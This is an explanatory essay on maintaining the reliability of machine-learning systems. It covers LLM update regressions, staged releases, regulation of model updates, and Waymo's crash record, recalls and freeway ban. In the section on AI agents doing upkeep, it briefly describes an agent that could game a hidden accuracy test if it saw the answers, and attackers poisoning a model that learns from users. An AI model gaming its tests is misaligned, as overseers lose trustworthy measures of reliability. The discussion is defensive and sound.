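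Even an update that improves average accuracy can cause update regressions, where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive versions of language models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, then compared the grades with people's. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini with the same prompt, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on the other. Across both sets, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong. (Yu and colleagues describe this as 28.0% of the judgements that the older model got right, but it fits their accuracy figures only as a share of all judgements.)

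The same update improved accuracy on both sets when a different prompt had the model grade passages by how well they answered a list of questions. An owner therefore can't assume that a newer model will suit every existing prompt. The smallest loss was between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, where 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so regressions may be rarer in tasks with clear answers. But a system that is 99.9% reliable can tolerate very few. If an update fixes every old failure but breaks 0.2% of the cases that used to work, reliability still falls to 99.8%.

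Ideally, a system would use the old version wherever the new one is likely to do worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looks for ways to predict those cases in small open models. In one case, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more with harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every update. This approach also requires running both models and reading their internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

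### When another company owns the model

Many organisations rent a language model from a provider and can't choose when it changes. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% in March to 2% in June, on a test that contained only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then showed that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could tell the two apart. The model's behaviour had changed with little loss of skill, but such a change can still break software that relies on the old behaviour.

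Some providers let customers stay on a fixed, dated version of a model and later withdraw it. Staying on one version avoids unexpected changes, but customers have to switch by the provider's deadline even if the old version still works perfectly for them.

Owners who can't retrain a model mostly correct it by rewriting its instructions, updating the documents it searches or changing its tools. These changes are quicker than retraining but can cause regressions in the same way. An instruction added to stop a customer-service model from promising refunds may also make it refuse refunds that customers are owed.

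### Testing and releasing a new version

Comparing a new version with the old one takes much less work than measuring its reliability from scratch. If both give the same answer to a case, both are right or both are wrong, so only the cases where they differ can make their failure rates differ. Suppose the insurer runs both versions on 100,000 recent letters and they disagree on 150. Staff need to read only those 150, and they find that the new version was right on 90, the old one on 50, and neither on 10. The new version therefore makes 40 fewer mistakes per 100,000 letters.

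This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions share, so the regular audit is still necessary. It is also harder to use for written answers, because two correct replies rarely have the same wording.

A cautious owner then releases the new version in stages. It first runs alongside the old one without affecting anything, then handles perhaps 1% of the letters. If its failure rate is ten times too high, the insurer will see about ten mistakes a day instead of one, and the other 99% of letters will be unaffected.

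Returning to the old version brings back its failures, and that version may no longer suit the current inputs. If the insurer has merged two departments, the old network will send letters to one that no longer exists. A rollback can also fail if the new version has changed the format of stored data, so engineers need to practise rolling back before an emergency.

### Staff and hidden costs

The model is usually a small part of what engineers have to maintain. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest being code that connects its parts. They described the difficulty of maintaining such systems as "changing anything changes everything". If an engineer removes one input, the model may give more weight to all the others. Another team may also be using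 the model's outputs without telling anyone, so improving the model can break a system that the model's engineers don't know about.

Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers in 2022 about how they kept models working. The engineers described retraining regularly, keeping old versions to fall back on, adding simple rules to catch known failures and taking turns being on call. Many had trouble with frequent false alarms, which people soon learn to ignore.

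Good figures for the total cost of upkeep are scarce. Regol and colleagues point out that the cost of retraining includes experts' work in collecting and cleaning the data and deploying the model, as well as computing time. If the insurer checks 3,000 letters a month at a minute each, the labelling alone takes 600 hours a year, or about a third of a full-time job. At four nines, it would take three or four full-time people.

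### Rules on updates

Makers of medical devices may need a regulator's permission before they correct a model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency published its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not general permission for a device to learn on its own or for its maker to replace the model freely.

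*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under one of these plans. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on patients whose data it had not trained on, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. A new version could meet these sensible requirements and still misdiagnose some patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly.

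Few makers use the plans. In Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, researchers report that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. The FDA didn't publish its first final guidance on the plans until December 2024, which may partly explain the low figure. The researchers suspect other barriers but haven't identified them.

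The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original assessment. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how detailed that plan must be.

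Most of these duties are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to August 2028 for others. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the law will take full effect in 2028.

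### Can AI do the upkeep?

AI agents can already take over much of the engineering work, such as writing tests, searching logs for the cause of a failure and preparing a new version, and people can review the results before release. This should make retraining cheaper and therefore worthwhile for smaller gains. Labels will not get cheaper as quickly, because an agent can't always find out the right answer. For example, if the insurer merges two departments and nobody tells the agent, the agent may conclude that the network is working perfectly.

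An agent that checks a network may share the network's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. OpenAI's agent failed at a fifth of its checks on training runs. An agent with that failure rate shouldn't be able to release a repair to a 99.9% reliable system by itself.

Continual learning, in which a model updates itself after every case, could remove the need for scheduled retraining. In Dasari's simulations of continual learning, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. But those models were given the right answer after every prediction, while an insurer may only discover a missorted letter when a customer complains weeks later. Attackers can also manipulate a model that learns from its users. If a spam filter learns from what people mark as legitimate, for example, spammers can open accounts and mark their own messages.

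A model that updates itself also skips the testing that normally comes before a release. Pan and colleagues recommend recording and testing every lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version, and having a person confirm the important changes. They also want an independent program, which the agent cannot alter, to block unauthorised actions. To check accuracy, the owner can keep a sample of recent cases with answers confirmed by people, and never let the agent see it. An agent with access to those answers could produce a version that passes the test without being more reliable. The owner also has to add new cases regularly, or the sample will stop resembling those the system now meets.

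## How did driverless cars reach high reliability, and what keeps it there?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

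| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) | Nines per mile, Waymo and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) | 8.0 and 6.7 |
| Set off an airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) | 6.5 and 5.8 |
| Caused any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) | 6.2 and 5.4 |

(The counts and nines follow from Waymo's published rates. The intervals, calculated from the counts, allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human figures.)

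Waymo's cars therefore have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, which is 6.2 nines per mile, or about three quarters of a nine more than human drivers. Waymo's researchers found similar reductions in an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Those figures are now 93% and 96%, over almost five times the distance.

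The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports, and Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The fair comparison is also with crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but 1.9 reported crashes, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

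Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but this seems to explain little of their safety advantage. In a study Waymo cites, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of the 183, were collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind. As with ambiguous inputs, better software may not be able to prevent some of the remaining failures.

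### Deaths

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths, so Waymo includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category and doesn't report them separately. Even if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate used in RAND's calculation.

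The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, and simulations support this. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. However, a simulation can only include the dangers its designers know about.

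### What the networks do and what surrounds them

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Neural networks use the readings to identify nearby objects and predict how they will move, and the software then chooses a path. alyssavance noted in 2022 that self-driving systems combined several models inside a larger framework instead of using one network trained to do everything.

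A driverless car can be 99.9999% reliable even if none of its neural networks is. At 25 miles per hour, a car takes 144 seconds to cover a mile, so a network that examined ten images a second and misread one in 1,000 would average more than one mistake per mile. Most such mistakes do no harm, because the next image or another sensor corrects them before the car has moved far. Different types of sensor are also less likely to fail together than several cameras would be, because they have different weaknesses. Darkness, for example, hampers a camera but not lidar.

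Operating limits keep the cars away from many of the inputs they can't handle. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the conditions for its Californian service. The service covers every type of road, all speed limits, rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice. Waymo can also close particular areas or roads at short notice. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars only use urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping somewhere safe. This is a form of abstention, and it reduces coverage because it can leave a passenger waiting at the kerb.

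A car can also ask a remote worker about a confusing scene. Karpathy told Patel that companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. Waymo says that the workers supply information while the software drives, and that an outside audit found its arrangements followed good practice.

Before release, each new version has to meet set criteria in tests of the vehicle, its driving and the operations around it. One standard is a simulated human driver who is sober and watching the danger, similar to the attentive driver ArthurB wanted as the benchmark. Waymo can compare its cars with this driver in simulated emergencies but not in crashes per mile, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

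Waymo has not published crash rates with any of these layers removed, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the 6.2 nines come from the networks.

### Forty years from the first demonstration

Karpathy dates the first demonstrations of self-driving to the 1980s and mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself in 1986. Google began its project in 2009. California first allowed driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018 (California State Assembly, 2026), and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Waymo passed one million driverless miles in early 2023. It passed 100 million in July 2025, according to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

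This history supports Karpathy's view that the work after a good demonstration takes far longer than the demonstration. We can't tell from it whether each nine took the same amount of work, because nobody measured the same kind of failure throughout. Outsiders could mistake slow progress for none. In June 2022, alyssavance described self-driving cars as apparently stuck in "perpetual beta mode", less than a year before Waymo reached its first million miles.

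Proving the later nines took many more miles. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in the first million miles. At the human rate in the table, ordinary drivers would have had about an 80% chance of driving that far without a serious injury crash, so doing the same would have proved very little about the cars. They would have needed about 14 million miles without a serious injury crash to show that they were better than people at avoiding them.

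### When an update makes the car worse

Waymo's crash record has stayed steady as the fleet has grown. The cumulative reduction in injury crashes was 82% after about 170 million miles, after 220 million (Waymo (2026)) and after 271 million. Cumulative figures can hide a recent rise in the crash rate, but if the injury crash rate had risen by half after the first 170 million miles, the latest figure would have dropped to about 79%.

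Other failures did increase, and one of them came from a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together, the two features sometimes led the cars to conclude that they were blocking a stopped school bus and drive on to make room for it, which neither feature had caused alone.

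The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and released a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal schedule. In December Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The number of nines again depends on the denominator. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles while the fault was widespread. With twelve citations over that distance, its reliability was 6.2 nines per mile. But most miles don't include a stopped school bus. If the cars met one every 10,000 miles, they broke the law at about 12 of 1,800 buses, which is 2.2 nines per bus. The true violation rate would be higher if some violations went unpunished, as the first known case did.

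The correction didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, says that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Here the car had behaved cautiously and the human safeguard failed. (Five human drivers passed the same bus.)

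In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

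### When the city changes

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote workers a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed. The power cut was a common-cause failure for the remote help, which had enough staff only when requests came at different times. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help.

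Flooding exposed a weakness that had been in Waymo's software for years. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with software dating back to March 2022. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. That day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. These measures reduced the probability $P(x)$ of meeting the dangerous input, but didn't make the cars better at handling it. In May, Waymo was still working on a permanent repair.

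Freeways have been the most persistent difficulty. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides on 12 November 2025 (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). By June 2026 it had issued a recall because cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 5 November 2026, three more cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November.

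California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

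The crash comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. The comparison therefore couldn't have revealed the problem with closed freeway lanes, and the cars' 6.2 nines per mile apply only to surface streets. Closed lanes may also be so rare that even a large freeway record would include few of them.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two further recalls that month. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already updated its cars to address this. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).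 Federal investigators are also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Because Waymo owns every car in its fleet, it can change them all in days, which few carmakers can do. A bad update can spread just as widely, so Waymo releases new versions in stages.

### Opening in a new city

Waymo operates in 15 US cities. To prepare for a new one, it runs trials on a closed course and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable" but still validates it in each new area before removing the driver. In California, it also needs the DMV's approval to expand its service area, according to the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026).

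Waymo's crash rates in individual cities give some support to the claim that the technology transfers. Its rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Atlanta, the newest of the five areas, has a rate of 0.81, but that is based on only about seven crashes in 8.6 million miles. Waymo has had no serious injury crashes there, though human drivers would have had only about two over that distance.

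None of the five areas gets much snow. Snow hides lane markings, changes the shape of the roadside and lengthens braking distances, so it affects both the networks' input and the car's handling. The crash data don't show how much reliability Waymo would lose in a snowy climate or how long it would take to regain it.

### Tesla's different design

Tesla relies on cameras and neural networks, without lidar or the detailed maps Waymo uses. Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, is well informed but not neutral. He told Patel that Waymo got an early start because "you can package up so many sensors", but he expects Tesla's approach to expand more easily.

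Official data are a poor basis for comparing Waymo's safety with Tesla's. NHTSA requires both companies to report crashes, but its reports don't include the miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless miles for each area, along with a list of the crashes it counted, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat to intervene if necessary, so the crash record from that period reflects the performance of the software and the employee together. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its crashes that year as confidential, which made it hard to tell a serious mistake from a scrape in a car park.

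### Have neural networks reached six nines?

Waymo's record shows that a system built around neural networks can drive more than 99.9999% of miles (six nines) without an injury crash on mapped city streets, but it doesn't show that a network can reach six nines by itself. The LessWrong commenter's broader point, that enough effort can produce such a system, is well supported. The warning about ongoing work is too, because the cars needed repeated corrections for school buses and construction zones even while their injury record stayed steady.

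Much of what makes the cars reliable has no close equivalent in a general-purpose language model. A car can usually slow down while it gathers more information, and stopping is often safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before. Waymo can also choose where and in what weather its cars drive, while users can ask a chatbot about anything. A developer could restrict a model to a few well-tested tasks, but the model would then no longer be general-purpose.

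Crashes are also easier to count than most of a language model's mistakes, because an airbag deployment is hard to dispute, while a false sentence in a report may go unnoticed for years.

A coding agent's speed makes the target even harder to meet. Patel suggested to Karpathy that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and imagined a coding agent held to the same standard. He added that an agent writes code continuously, so it would finish seven years of human work much sooner. If it worked 1,000 times as fast as a person and was equally reliable per line, it would make its first serious mistake after about two and a half days.
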